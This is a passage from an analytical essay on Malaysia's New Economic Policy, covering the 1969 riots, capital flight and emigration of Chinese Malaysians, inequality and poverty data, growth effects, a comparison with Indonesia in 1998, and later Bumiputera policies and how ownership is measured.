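The Malaysian writer and human rights campaigner Kua Kia Soong goes further, arguing that the riots were part of a seizure of power. The South China Morning Post reported in 2007 that he had spent three months reading declassified papers at the Public Record Office in London, and that he blamed Razak and others for engineering the violence. His 2019 Malaysiakini column, *50 years on, it's time to declassify the secrets of May 13*, describes the riots as an organised attack on the Chinese of Kuala Lumpur. In his account, a rising class of Malay state capitalists wanted a pretext to remove the Tunku and wanted to warn everyone else not to challenge Malay supremacy.

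Kua's documents are mostly reports by British diplomats. *Racial conflict in Malaysia* quotes their telegrams and discusses them alongside the arrests and the transfer of power to Razak's council. British officials concluded early on that Malay leaders were using the emergency to secure Malay dominance and push the Tunku aside. This is evidence of what those leaders did once the riots had begun, but it does not show that they had planned the riots. The diplomats also relied heavily on what Malaysian officials and journalists told them.

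Other writers agree that UMNO politicians bear some blame but disagree about their intentions. *History's Take on May 13*, a student project that compares the main accounts, summarises two of them. Slimming thought that UMNO had encouraged the confrontation and deliberately ignored the signs of violence. Goh Cheng Teik, who published a study in 1971, attributed the riots to a series of rational decisions by anxious people. If Goh was right, each side could have made the riots more likely without wanting them.

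Malaysia's own records might settle the matter, but they remain closed. Show's *Narrating the racial riots of 13 May 1969* describes the historical evidence as scarce because the government has ignored calls to release its documents. Bowring's *Digging up Malaysia's Racial Past* (2007) reports that officials came close to banning Kua's book that year. Kua is hardly neutral, since he was among those the police detained in 1987, but that does not make him wrong. The papers he found are good evidence for his claim that Razak's circle used the emergency to take control, but weak evidence for his claim that it planned the killing.

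The coercion view can hold even if nobody planned the riots of 13 May 1969. Chinese families had seen what could happen when Malay politicians felt threatened, and some politicians kept reminding them. After the governing coalition lost Penang in 2008, UMNO supporters marched there and asked, on a banner, whether the state's new government wanted another 13 May.

### Money that left

Owners who distrusted the government could move their money abroad. In the best-known estimate, from 1986, the American bank Morgan Guaranty put capital flight from Malaysia at about 12 billion US dollars between 1976 and 1985. That is roughly 5 per cent of the country's output over those ten years.

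Nobody can observe capital flight directly, so such estimates work by subtraction. Suppose a country borrows 5 billion dollars abroad in a year and receives 1 billion in foreign investment. It uses 3 billion to cover the gap between its foreign earnings and its foreign spending, and adds 1 billion to its reserves. That accounts for 4 of the 6 billion dollars that came in, and the estimate counts the remaining 2 billion as capital flight.

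This method cannot identify who moved the money. The 12 billion may include Malay politicians' savings, ordinary investments abroad and errors in the trade statistics. Depending on how officials recorded them, it could also include some of the state's purchases of British company shares in London. The figure leaves out whatever people moved in the first years after the riots. Chinese owners probably accounted for much of the total, since they owned most private Malaysian businesses and had the clearest motive, but nobody has established their share.

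### People who left

Emigrants are easier to count because most countries record where people were born in their censuses. In 2011 the World Bank used such figures to estimate how many people born in Malaysia lived abroad.

| Country of residence | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (citizens and permanent residents only) | 120,000 | 195,000 | 304,000 | 386,000 |
| Australia | 32,000 | 73,000 | 79,000 | 102,000 |
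| United States | 11,000 | 33,000 | 52,000 | 61,000 |
| United Kingdom | 45,000 | 44,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 |
| All countries with figures | 286,000 | 452,000 | 658,000 | 827,000 |

Several of the figures for 2010 are projections from earlier censuses. The table also omits foreigners who live in Singapore on temporary passes, because Singapore does not publish where they were born. The World Bank thought it most likely that 15 per cent of them came from Malaysia, which would bring the world total for 2010 to about a million. Its other assumptions gave totals of up to 1.4 million.

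About 335,000 of the million were over 25 and had studied beyond secondary school. Malaysia had relatively few such people, so the loss was proportionally large. By the World Bank's figures, about a third of highly educated adults born in Malaysia were living abroad in 1990, the year the NEP was due to end. The proportion had fallen to about a fifth by 2000 because Malaysia was producing many more graduates. Not all the highly educated emigrants had trained at Malaysia's expense. About a third of those living in rich countries other than Singapore in 1990 had arrived before they were 22, and many of these had probably gone abroad to study.

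Most of the emigrants were Chinese. In 2010, 88 per cent of Malaysian-born residents of Singapore were Chinese, compared with about a quarter of Malaysia's population. Singapore is next door and has a Chinese majority, so it would have attracted many Chinese Malaysians under any policy. But the pattern was similar in the United States, where 61 per cent of Malaysian-born adults spoke a Chinese language at home in 2000 and only 10 per cent spoke Malay.

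The World Bank also asked emigrants about their motives, in an online survey that 194 people answered in February 2011. Each could name three main reasons why Malaysians left. Two thirds chose better career prospects, 60 per cent a sense of social injustice, and 54 per cent better pay. Asked what might persuade people to return, 87 per cent chose a shift from preferences based on race to help based on need. *Quantifying the Malaysian Brain Drain and an Investigation of its Key Determinants* (2011), a journal article that uses the same survey, warns that the sample cannot be taken to represent emigrants as a whole. More than half of the respondents were students, and 81 per cent were Chinese. They answered four decades after the NEP began, so their responses are weak evidence of why a teacher left in 1975.

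No survey could fully separate these motives, because a Chinese doctor who expects slower promotion in a Malaysian public hospital could truthfully answer either "career prospects" or "social injustice". Ng reports that Malays received about 80 per cent of new public sector jobs from 1978 to 1980, and that Chinese officials with good qualifications and long service were promoted more slowly than Malay colleagues. In 1971 Razak's government had promised that no group would feel any sense of deprivation. In its 2010 reform plan, the Malaysian government admitted that overzealous officials had left non-Bumiputera feeling deprived and discriminated against, and that this had helped push many professionals abroad.

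People appear to have continued to leave since then. The United Nations estimated that 1.86 million people born in Malaysia lived abroad in 2020, equal to 5 to 6 per cent of the country's population. This is not directly comparable with the World Bank's figure of one million, because the UN seems to assume that a much larger share of Singapore's temporary residents are Malaysian. In late 2025 Malaysia's registration department reported that about 61,000 people had given up their citizenship in roughly five years, nearly all of them to become Singaporean.

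### Why the Chinese share of the population fell

The Chinese share of Malaysia's population fell from 34.2 per cent in 1970 to 27.1 per cent in 1991. Emigration explains only part of this fall, though some Malaysians treat it as a measure of how many people the NEP drove out. The number of Chinese in the country grew by 41 per cent, from 3.6 million to 5 million, while the Bumiputera population grew by 86 per cent.

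Immigration accounts for some of the fall. Ng gives official figures in which "others" rose from 185,000 people to 1.4 million, and by 1991 this category probably consisted mostly of foreign workers. The table removes this category, and then adds everyone born in Malaysia who lived abroad in 1990, as if they were all Chinese.

| Chinese share of the population (per cent) | 1970 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
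| Official figures | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| Without "others" | 34.8 | 29.3 |
| Without "others", if nobody had emigrated | | 31.1 |

With "others" excluded, the share fell by 5.5 percentage points, and on this rough calculation emigration explains less than 2 of them. The calculation overstates the effect of emigration by counting some emigrants who were not Chinese and some who had left before 1970, but understates it by leaving out Malaysians on temporary passes in Singapore and children born to emigrants abroad. Even if 45 per cent of Singapore's temporary residents in 1990 were Malaysian, the highest proportion the World Bank considered, emigration would explain less than half of the fall.

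Most of the rest came from differences in birth rates. By the late 1980s Malay women were having about twice as many children as Chinese women, who were more likely to live in cities. Ng, writing in 1998, considered the falling Chinese birth rate the most crucial issue facing the Chinese community, because it could marginalize the community in Malaysian society.

Even if every emigrant in the 1990 count was Chinese, the calculation implies that only about one in twelve Chinese people born in Malaysia lived abroad. The NEP may have driven out a large part of the educated elite, but the great majority of Chinese Malaysians stayed.

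### What the minority kept

Defenders of the policy can point out that those who stayed kept a great deal. Most owners of company shares kept them and became richer. Chinese Malaysians could vote, and most voted for the opposition without losing their citizenship or shops. The state went on funding Chinese-language primary schools, and private Chinese secondary schools survived, though the government refused to allow a Chinese university. The government could detain people at will and had a compliant parliament, so it could have taken much more.

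The main weakness of the coercion view is that coercion cannot by itself explain why the government did not go further. It can explain why Chinese Malaysians did not resist the NEP more openly, but a government with less to fear from resistance should, if anything, have been tempted to take more.

The possibility of leaving may fill part of this gap. Suppose a doctor earns 100 in Malaysia and could earn 130 in Australia, and living near her family is worth 50 to her. Staying is then worth 150 and leaving 130. The state can make her worse off by up to 20 by denying her promotions or refusing her son a university place. If it does more, she leaves, and the state loses her taxes and skills. Money is usually easier to move than a family, so the limit for investors was probably lower.

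The government sometimes responded to this kind of pressure. It relaxed its ownership rules after private investment fell in the 1980s. According to Ng, the fees and living costs of the many non-Malay students going abroad added to a severe drain on foreign exchange in the early 1980s, which prompted the government to let foreign universities open branches in Malaysia. The university quotas stayed, but families who could afford the fees gained an alternative at home.

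Emigration did not always strengthen the people who remained. The doctor's departure hurt the state only if the state wanted to keep her. Some officials may have been content to see her go, because her departure opened a post for a Malay doctor and meant one fewer vote for the opposition. The people most able to leave were also among those best able to organise and argue, so each departure slightly weakened the opposition even as it gave the government a reason for moderation.

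### People who could neither bargain nor leave

Poor Chinese Malaysians had none of the doctor's options. The new villages received about 0.5 per cent of the money that Ng lists for them and the main rural development programmes in the government's plans for 1981 to 1990. Poverty among Chinese households on the peninsula still fell from 26 per cent in 1970 to 5.7 per cent in 1990, which Ng credits to economic growth and the community's own efforts.

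Many Indian Malaysians were in a weaker position. Indians made up less than a tenth of the population and were too scattered to form a majority in any constituency, and many worked on plantations. Those without citizenship had the least protection. A 1968 law required non-citizens to have work permits. After the government began enforcing it in 1969, about 60,000 Indian workers are thought to have returned to India, some after a lifetime in Malaysia. This was the closest the government came to expulsion in this period, and the labourers it affected owned almost nothing.

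Indians who stayed shared in the country's growth but gained little from restructuring. Their poverty rate on the peninsula fell from 39 to 8 per cent, and their share of university degree students rose. But they owned just 1 per cent of company share capital in both 1970 and 1990, and their share of registered professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, fell from 17.4 per cent in 1980 to 13.2 per cent in 1990. State agencies bought the British plantation companies, but Indian estate workers could not buy units in the trust that held the shares, because the units were only for Bumiputera.

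The Orang Asli, the aboriginal peoples of the peninsula, count as Bumiputera, although Article 153 does not name them. They make up well under 1 per cent of the population. A 1954 law allowed state governments to take back the land they lived on, and officials understood it to require payment only for crops and trees. In 1995 the Selangor government and the highway authority removed Temuan families from land near Kuala Lumpur to build a road to the new airport. They paid the families for their houses and crops but not for the land. The families sued, and in 2002 the High Court ruled that the land had been theirs by custom and that the constitution entitled them to compensation for it.

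This happened after the NEP ended, but the same law had been in force throughout it. The government, which had paid British shareholders the market price for their plantations, took land from some of the country's poorest Bumiputera without paying for it. The Temuan had few votes and no capital to move abroad, and no minister depended on them for investment.

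## What the policy achieved and what it cost

Poor Malaysians had little influence over the NEP, but poverty fell quickly while it ran. The government aimed to cut Peninsular Malaysia's poverty rate from 49.3 per cent in 1970 to 16.7 per cent in 1990, according to *Interethnic income inequality in Malaysia*, an article on the Economic History of Malaysia website. The official rate in 1990 was 15 per cent, below the target. The rate among Malays was 20.8 per cent, less than a third of its 1970 level.

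The government more than doubled its poverty line in 2020, so newer rates are not comparable with these. *Statistics on Poverty*, from the Department of Statistics Malaysia, puts the 2024 rate at 5.1 per cent under the new line. It was 6.6 per cent for Bumiputera, 3.1 for Indians and 1.5 for Chinese. Sabah, where most citizens are Bumiputera, had the highest rate of any state, at 17.7 per cent.

Explaining why the Malay majority didn't take more from other groups depends partly on how much of the rise in Malay incomes the NEP caused. If growth would have raised those incomes just as fast without preferences, Malays had little to gain from taking anything. But if the preferences caused much of the rise, stronger ones might have looked tempting.

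### The gap between Chinese and Malay incomes

Thillainathan and Cheong collected figures on the ratio of average Chinese to average Malay household income. The figures up to 1985 cover the peninsula, while those from 1990 cover the whole country and include other Bumiputera.

| Year | 1957–58 | 1970 | 1976 | 1979 | 1985 | 1990 | 1997 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese income as a multiple of Malay or Bumiputera income | 2.16 | 2.29 | 2.28 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

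The gap hardly changed in the NEP's first six years. It then narrowed until the mid-1980s, when the government was pressing hardest on private companies, and widened again in the boom of the 1990s, after the government had relaxed its rules. This is some evidence that growth alone does not close the gap. But EHM warns that the surveys before 1984 are inconsistent, so the sharp fall in the late 1970s may be partly an artefact. The gap narrowed again after 2000 and has changed little since about 2014.

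In *Ethnic inequality and poverty in Malaysia since May 1969. Part 1* (2020), the economist Martin Ravallion finds that Bumiputera incomes grew fastest over fifty years, which substantially reduced relative inequality between the groups. He stresses that a gap can shrink as a ratio and still grow in ringgit. At 1978 prices, the average Chinese household on the peninsula earned about 356 ringgit a month more than the average Malay household in 1970, and about 470 more in the mid-1980s. A Malay family that compared itself with its Chinese neighbours could reasonably have felt that it had fallen further behind.

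Part of today's ethnic income gap is a gap between urban and rural areas. EHM reports that 94 per cent of working-age Chinese live in urban areas, compared with 70 per cent of Bumiputera. Nationally, the median Bumiputera household's income was 73 per cent of the median Chinese household's in 2019. The figure is above 80 per cent within urban areas, and above 90 per cent among the poorest 40 per cent of urban households.

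### Who gained within each group

Data on income inequality among Malays give only limited support to a complaint Malaysians often make, that the NEP mainly enriched Malays with connections. The usual measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if one household has all of it. Among Malays on the peninsula, it rose from 0.342 in 1957–58 to 0.466 in 1970, before the policy began. It reached 0.506 in 1976 and fell back to 0.469 by the mid-1980s.

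By then the coefficient for everyone on the peninsula was 0.480, hardly higher than for Malays alone, so closing the ethnic gap completely would have left most of the inequality in place.

These figures come from household surveys, which miss many of the richest people. Khalid and Yang (2019), in *Income Inequality and Ethnic Cleavages in Malaysia*, corrected for this. They started from the survey records, which let them identify ethnicity only from 2002, and used tax data to give high earners more weight. They then scaled incomes up to match the national accounts and added the profits that companies retain instead of paying out, since these also belong to the shareholders. For 2014, the survey alone gives the richest 1 per cent of adults about 8 per cent of all income. The tax correction raises this to 13 per cent, and adding retained profits raises it to 15.

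Even with these corrections, inequality fell between 2002 and 2014. The top 1 per cent's share dropped from 19 to 15 per cent, and the poorer half's share rose from 16 to 19. Khalid and Yang report in a summary for the LSE's business blog that incomes in the poorer half grew at similar rates in each group, at 5.4 per cent a year for Bumiputera, 4.9 for Chinese and 4.7 for Indians. But within the richest 1 per cent, average Bumiputera income grew by 8.3 per cent a year while average Chinese income fell slightly. Chinese adults still made up 60 per cent of this top group in 2014, down from 72.

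The fall in rich Chinese incomes is less certain than it looks. Nobody has records of which individuals own the retained profits, so Khalid and Yang divided them between ethnic groups using the flawed official ownership statistics. They also had to leave out profits that Malaysian-owned companies keep abroad. Malaysian direct investment abroad rose from 18 per cent of national income in 2002 to 67 per cent in 2016. If Chinese owners made much of that investment, some of the income they seem to have lost was in other countries.

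*Measuring Top Incomes using Tax Data* (Khalid and Rosli, 2025) applied a similar tax correction to 2016–2022. It did not add retained profits, so its estimates are lower and do not continue the earlier series. In 2022 Chinese Malaysians were 24 per cent of income recipients but 56.5 per cent of the top 1 per cent. Bumiputera were 34 per cent of the top 1 per cent and 70 per cent of the poorer half.

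Khalid and Rosli also find that the top 1 per cent's share rose from 10.6 to 11.4 per cent over these six years. This is weaker evidence, because the tax authority stopped publishing the necessary tables after 2018 and they had to project later shares from earlier growth. Official figures show inequality falling more recently. According to DOSM's *Statistics on Income Inequality* (2025), the Gini coefficient for household income fell from 0.404 in 2022 to 0.390 in 2024. *Inequality in Malaysia*, a paper from the Khazanah Research Institute, had questioned earlier official reports of steeply falling inequality.

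### How much of this the NEP caused

On Thillainathan and Cheong's figures, Malay household income rose by about 340 ringgit a month, at 1978 prices, between 1970 and the mid-1980s. It would have risen by about 240 ringgit if it had grown only as fast as the average for the whole peninsula. Roughly 70 per cent of the gain therefore came from growth that all groups shared, and 30 per cent from Malay income growing faster than the average.

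Ravallion asks a similar question about poverty in *Ethnic inequality and poverty in Malaysia since May 1969. Part 2* (2020), using surveys spanning fifty years. He concludes that redistribution between ethnic groups helped reduce poverty. Khalid and Yang quote an early version of his work, which attributes about 10 per cent of the reduction to smaller gaps between the groups' average incomes. With a poverty line that rises as the country gets richer, the figure is about 17 per cent. Both shares are lower than 30 per cent, probably in part because Ravallion counts the poor of every group, and poor Chinese and Indian families gained nothing when income shifted towards Malays.

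These calculations separate catching up from general growth, but they don't show why Malays caught up. A comparison with the years before the NEP helps a little. After inflation, Malay household income grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1957–58 to 1970 and by almost 6 per cent a year from 1970 to the mid-1980s. Chinese income growth also rose, from about 2.5 to almost 4 per cent. Anything that helped both groups equally, such as better export prices, can't explain why Malay growth sped up by about 2.5 percentage points more than Chinese growth.

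Other changes did help Malays more, though. Many were leaving low-paid farm work for the new export factories, and some would have done so without any preference. Governments in the 1960s had also spent on rural development, and children who went to school then were starting work in the 1970s. But the NEP included state preferences in hiring and education, so a study that controlled for schooling and better jobs would also remove some of the policy's effect. If the preferences held back Chinese incomes, the difference of 2.5 points overstates what Malays gained.

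Malaysia's neighbours also reduced poverty. By Indonesia's official count, its poverty rate fell from about 40 per cent in 1976 to about 15 per cent in 1990, without a programme of ethnic preference on Malaysia's scale. Poverty also fell greatly in Thailand, which had no programme of ethnic preference. Each country draws its own poverty line, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, poverty in Malaysia would very likely have fallen a long way without the NEP, though it is much less certain that Malays would have caught up with the Chinese as quickly.

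### Whether the policy slowed growth

Thillainathan and Cheong argue that the policy slowed growth. Growth averaged 6.35 per cent a year from 1976 to 1986, when the state interfered most with private firms, and 7.6 per cent from 1987 to 1998, after it had relaxed the rules. Without the deep recession of 1998, the later average would be 8.9 per cent. Private investment rose from 16.6 per cent of output in the first period to 29 per cent in the 1990s.

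Critics also blame the policy for economic damage that took longer to appear. State-linked banks lent freely to favoured Bumiputera companies, many of which collapsed in the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998. The government then took several of them back, and by 2010 state-linked companies made up 37 per cent of the stock market's value. From 2000 to 2010 private investment averaged only 10.5 per cent of national income. Gomez notes that by 2021, after fifty years of efforts to create a Malay business class, no Bumiputera individual owned any of the twenty largest companies on the stock exchange.

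Education may have suffered too. Thillainathan and Cheong cite a 2009 survey of first-year engineering students. Among those who entered university through a national examination taken by all ethnic groups, 62 per cent got A grades, compared with 14 per cent of those who entered through a preparatory course taken mostly by Bumiputera. The survey covers only the first year, and the weaker students may have caught up later.

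Ravallion, as quoted by Khalid and Yang, sees no sign that the NEP reduced growth. The economy grew by about 6 per cent a year in the decade before the policy and by 6.7 per cent a year during it. Few developing countries did better, and Thailand, which had no such policy, grew at about the same rate.

Comparing periods is a weak test for either side because both Malaysia's rules and world trade changed between 1976–1986 and 1987–1998. In 1985 five large economies agreed to push down the dollar, and the yen rose so much that Japanese manufacturers moved production to cheaper countries. Thailand and Indonesia boomed at the same time as Malaysia. Oil also contributed to the good record of the 1970s.

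Such comparisons also could not reveal a moderate loss. If Malaysia had grown by 7.2 per cent a year without the NEP, instead of 6.7 per cent with it, its output in 1990 would have been about 10 per cent higher. That is a lot of money, but growth ordinarily varies by much more than half a percentage point from one decade to the next.

In the mid-1980s the average Malay household earned about 19 per cent more than it would have if its income had only kept pace with the national average. If the NEP caused all of this gain, it left Malay households better off as long as it slowed growth by less than about 1.2 percentage points a year. Chinese households' share of income shrank, and any loss of growth would have reduced their incomes further.

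The policy seems to have had a moderate economic cost, probably concentrated in the years after 1976. The best evidence for this is that private investment rose after the government eased its demands on owners. This supports the view that each side needed the other, because the government had seen how investors reacted to share quotas and had reason to expect a much worse reaction to confiscation.

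### Whether it kept the peace

Since the NEP began, Malaysia has had no ethnic riot on the scale of 1969, though it has had smaller ones. In March 2001, fighting between Malays and Indians in Kampung Medan, a poor district near Kuala Lumpur, killed six people.

The timing does not fit well with the simplest version of the claim, that Malays stopped rioting because they were catching up. There was no large riot between 1970 and 1976, though the income gap was as wide at the end of that period as at the start. Hope may have been enough to prevent one, since a family whose son had just won a university place might be patient about its income. But fear of the security laws may have been enough too.

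*Ethnicity and Inequality in Malaysia*, a working paper on why widespread violence has not returned, criticises most accounts for giving the state too central a role and neglecting disputes within each group. Gomez describes one way such disputes could matter. He argues that preferences for Bumiputera lead them to compete for contracts and licences less with other ethnic groups and more with each other. A Malay contractor who loses a reserved contract has lost it to another Malay, even if a Chinese firm then does the building work. This shift might reduce ethnic violence without making anyone more content.

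### The same crisis in Indonesia

The Asian financial crisis began in Thailand in July 1997, when investors pulled their money out and the currency collapsed. It soon reached Malaysia and Indonesia. In both countries, most of the majority was Muslim and spoke Malay or a closely related language, and the Chinese minority was richer.

In Indonesia, President Suharto had ruled for three decades. His government had closed Chinese schools and banned the public display of Chinese writing, but had given a few Chinese tycoons monopolies. In early May 1998 it raised fuel prices, and on 12 May security forces shot dead four student protesters in Jakarta. Over the next few days, crowds looted and burned Chinese shops and homes in Jakarta, Solo and other cities. More than a thousand people died, most of them poor Indonesians trapped by fire in shopping centres. A government-appointed fact-finding team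 verified 52 rapes, and most of the victims of sexual violence were Chinese. The team also found signs that organised groups had provoked some of the rioting and that the security forces had failed to stop it. Suharto resigned on 21 May, and many Chinese families fled abroad.

Nothing like this happened in Malaysia. In September 1998 Mahathir dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, and large protests followed, but the protesters were mainly Malays and their target was Mahathir. In the 1999 election UMNO lost many Malay votes, and Chinese voters helped the governing coalition keep its two-thirds majority.

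The NEP may explain some of the difference, though the two countries also differed in many other ways. By 1998 Malaysia had a large Malay middle class with jobs, houses and savings to lose in a riot, and the best-known beneficiaries of state favours included Malay tycoons.

| | Malaysia | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output in 1998 | −7.4 per cent | −13.1 per cent |
| Rise in consumer prices in 1998 | about 5 per cent | about 58 per cent |
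| Chinese share of the population | about a quarter | probably 1 to 3 per cent |
| Government | stayed in power | collapsed in May |

Indonesia's crisis was much deeper than Malaysia's. Food prices rose far beyond what poor families could pay, and many people blamed Chinese shopkeepers. Unemployment in Malaysia stayed below 4 per cent, partly because the government could send foreign workers home. The Malaysian police also kept control of the streets throughout.

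The comparison with Indonesia shows that mutual economic dependence is not enough to protect a minority. Chinese business was at least as important to Indonesia's economy as to Malaysia's, and both governments badly needed investors in 1998, but this did not protect Chinese shops in Indonesia. Fear of capital flight may restrain a finance minister, but it does not restrain looters or officers who hope to gain from disorder. A minority therefore also needs a government that is able and willing to restrain other people.

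### The size of the minority

Malaysia's Chinese minority is unusually large for Southeast Asia. Khalid and Yang write in an article for the LSE that the Chinese in the region are usually a tiny share of the population but dominate the economy. They cite an estimate that the Chinese in the Philippines are about 1 per cent of the population and own well over half of the wealth.

A minority's size has little effect on how much the majority could gain by taking its property. Suppose the minority owns 40 per cent of a country's wealth. If it makes up 25 per cent of the population, seizing everything would give each member of the majority about half the country's average wealth per person. If it makes up 2 per cent, each would get about two fifths. But the majority would have to overpower more than twelve times as many people to seize the larger minority's property.

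A large minority also has votes that a governing party may need, as UMNO did in 1999. A minority of 2 per cent could rarely have offered as much. A quarter of the population cannot all be rich, and most Chinese Malaysians were employees, hawkers, small shopkeepers or farmers. A Malay family was therefore more likely to know Chinese people who were no better off than itself. A quarter of the population would also find it much harder to find somewhere else to live, and the state would find it much harder to replace them.

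But a larger minority can also be in more danger. A minority of 2 per cent could never have frightened the majority at the polls, as parties with mainly Chinese support did in 1969. Elsewhere in the region, a minority's size does not predict violence well. The Philippines, with its very small Chinese minority, had a wave of kidnappings of Chinese businesspeople in the 1990s but no riots like Jakarta's. In Thailand, where people of Chinese descent are perhaps a tenth of the population or more, many families had taken Thai names and married Thais, and the crisis of 1997 brought no anti-Chinese riots.

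### Which explanations the outcomes support

The income figures strengthen the view that growth helped Malaysia afford the transfer. Most of the rise in Malay incomes up to the mid-1980s would have come from ordinary growth, so the government needed less from other groups. But growth stopped in 1985 and again in 1998, and the government still left Chinese property alone both times.

The growth debate supports the view that each side needed the other, because investment recovered when the state demanded less. But Indonesia shows that this need protects a minority only while the state keeps order. Malaysia's strong police and army therefore seem important in explaining the peace, as the coercion view would suggest, but not in explaining the leaders' own restraint.

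The bargain view is the hardest to test with these outcomes. The 1999 election suggests that Chinese votes still mattered thirty years after the MCA's collapse. But a minority that makes up a quarter of the population provides votes, skills and capital, and could also resist. A government will behave in much the same way whichever of these concerns it most, and Malaysia has never had a Chinese minority small enough to show which mattered most.

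## Why a twenty-year policy did not end

Malaysia's government left Chinese property alone through two recessions, but it kept the preferences for Bumiputera long after 1990, the last year of the NEP's plan. A minority that accepts a limited transfer has to worry about how long it will last and whether the majority will demand more. In Malaysia the preferences have lasted more than fifty years, but the government now demands less from most private companies than it did in the 1970s.

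### Two readings of 1990

Critics say the policy was meant to expire in 1990 and that the government ignored the date. Defenders say 1990 was a target date for Bumiputera to own 30 per cent of company shares, and that the preferences should continue until they do.

The original wording fits the defenders' reading better. In 1971 the planners wanted Malays and other indigenous people to become full partners in the economy "within one generation", and noted that creating a Malay business community might take longer. In the fuller version of 1976, jobs at every level were to match the country's ethnic make-up by 1990, and Bumiputera were to "own and operate at least 30%" of productive wealth. Lee compares the two versions in his 2022 article and finds that the policy did not commit to any course once the date came or Bumiputera reached the targets. He thinks people were wrong to expect all the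 preferences to end together in 1990.

The mistake was easy to make, since the 1976 plan covered 1971 to 1990 and gave no later date. But if preferences are a way of reaching targets, as the defenders hold, the government should at least reduce them where Bumiputera have already reached the target. According to Lee, Bumiputera had reached the targets for public sector jobs and university places by 1990, but the government hardly considered reducing either preference. It pointed to the missed target for share ownership and kept the whole system.

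### The policies that followed

The Chinese-based parties in the governing coalition asked for an end to ethnic quotas well before 1990. At a 1984 seminar, Gerakan presented estimates that Bumiputera already owned more than 30 per cent of company shares, and its president, Lim Keng Yaik, called for the quotas to end as quickly as possible. But members at UMNO's 1989 assembly demanded that the NEP continue.

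In January 1989 the government set up a council of 150 people, half of them Bumiputera, to recommend a successor policy. The working group on restructuring argued so bitterly that some members walked out. The MCA proposed help based on merit and need instead of ethnicity, but eventually dropped the idea. One reason, a council member later told Lee, was that non-Malay students could be surer of university places under an ethnic quota than under a quota for the poor. Presumably this was because most poor families were Malay.

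Lee shows that redistribution expanded under the National Development Policy of 1991, through a new savings fund, new lenders for small Bumiputera businesses and continued preference in government purchasing. Many Malaysians believed it had shrunk, because the policy put more emphasis on growth and set no firm target or end date for Bumiputera ownership. Chinese Malaysians welcomed the policy despite this expansion, because the economy was booming, the government was deregulating business, and new private colleges took students whom the state universities had turned away.

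| Date | Policy | Effect on the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2000 | National Development Policy | Continues and expands them without an end date |
| 2001–2010 | National Vision Policy | Sets 2010 as a new date for the 30 per cent target; opens a tenth of the places in some Bumiputera-only programmes to others |
| 2009 | Relaxation of ownership rules | Ends or reduces share requirements for many companies |
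| 2010 | New Economic Model | Promises help based on need and merit; the government retreats after Malay protests |
| From 2012 | Bumiputera Economic Transformation Programme | Adds support for promising Bumiputera firms |
| 2019 | Shared Prosperity Vision 2030 | Restates the 30 per cent target |
| To 2035 | Bumiputera Economic Transformation Plan 2035 (PuTERA35) | Aims for Bumiputera companies to produce 31 per cent of national output |

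Najib Razak, the son of the prime minister who introduced the NEP, relaxed the policy in 2009 to win back non-Malay voters. The governing coalition had lost its two-thirds majority the year before. His government dropped the ownership requirement in various service industries and lowered it for companies joining the stock exchange. In the 1990s these companies had to have 30 per cent Bumiputera ownership, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *Enhanced Bumi allocation process to improve time-to-market of IPOs*. They now have to allocate 12.5 per cent of their shares to approved Bumiputera investors, and offer Bumiputera at least half of the shares they sell to the Malaysian public by ballot, according to the regulator's *Bumiputera equity requirement for public listed companies*. If approved investors pay half of what the shares are worth, cutting their allocation from 30 to 12.5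 per cent lowers the old owners' loss from 15 to about 6 per cent of the company's value.

The same year, the government founded Ekuinas, a state investment fund, to promote Bumiputera ownership where companies no longer had to. This moved some of the cost from company owners to taxpayers.

Najib's New Economic Model of 2010 went further in its language, stating that affirmative action would treat the poorest 40 per cent of households equally, whatever their ethnicity. Perkasa, a new Malay pressure group, led a fierce campaign against it, and Najib gave way. Lee thinks both sides misread the plan, which would have chosen more capable Bumiputera firms but left most of the existing system alone.

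### How to measure 30 per cent

By the official count, the Bumiputera share of company capital stayed between 19 and 23 per cent from 1990 to 2011, then fell to 16 per cent in 2015. In 2006, a private study by the Centre for Public Policy Studies in Kuala Lumpur put the share near 45 per cent, when the official figure was near 19. Government leaders rejected the study, the institute behind it withdrew it, and the centre's director, Lim Teck Ghee, resigned.

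Lee explains in his 2021 paper how the centre's method differed from the official one. The centre covered only listed companies, valued their shares at market prices, and counted 70 per cent of the government's own holdings as Bumiputera. Official statistics also cover unlisted companies, use face value, and count trust agencies' shares as Bumiputera, but leave out the government's own shares altogether. Leaving them out made little difference in 1971, when the government owned 0.5 per cent of company capital, but state-linked companies have since grown to about 40 per cent of the stock market.

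In an invented example, the companies on the stock exchange are worth 100 ringgit in total. Bumiputera individuals and trust agencies own 12, other Malaysians 24, foreigners 24 and the government 40.

| How to count | Calculation | Bumiputera share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the government's shares, as officials do | 12 / 60 | 20 |
| Include the government's shares, but assign them to no ethnic group | 12 / 100 | 12 |
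| Count 70 per cent of the government's shares as Bumiputera | (12 + 28) / 100 | 40 |
| Leave out both the government and foreigners | 12 / 36 | 33 |

Two of these methods put Bumiputera ownership above 30 per cent and two put it below, although all of them measure the same holdings. The government's shares are the hardest to classify. State-linked companies have given many Malays jobs and management experience, so there is a case for counting these companies among the policy's achievements. But a Malay farmer can't sell his portion of a state company or leave it to his children.

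Measured Bumiputera ownership also depends on whether shares are valued at market prices or at face value. In the figures Jomo cites for listed companies in the late 1980s, it was higher at market prices.

Leaving out foreigners raises the Bumiputera share, but it also raises the target. The planners wanted Bumiputera to own 30 per cent and other Malaysians 40, which would have given Bumiputera 43 per cent of all Malaysian-owned shares. The official figures imply that they had about 26 per cent of these in 1990 and about 29 per cent in 2015, still well short. Their official share of the total fell between those years only because foreigners' share rose from 25 to 45 per cent.

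Bumiputera individuals far exceeded their part of the target, with 10.1 per cent by 1985 and 14.2 per cent by 1990 against a goal of 7.4, while trust agencies had only 5.1 per cent against a goal of 22.6. Part of the individuals' gain probably consists of shares that state bodies passed to the savings fund for Bumiputera. Even so, Lee reasonably objects that the government used the overall shortfall to justify giving more shares to individuals, especially through the privatisations of the 1990s.

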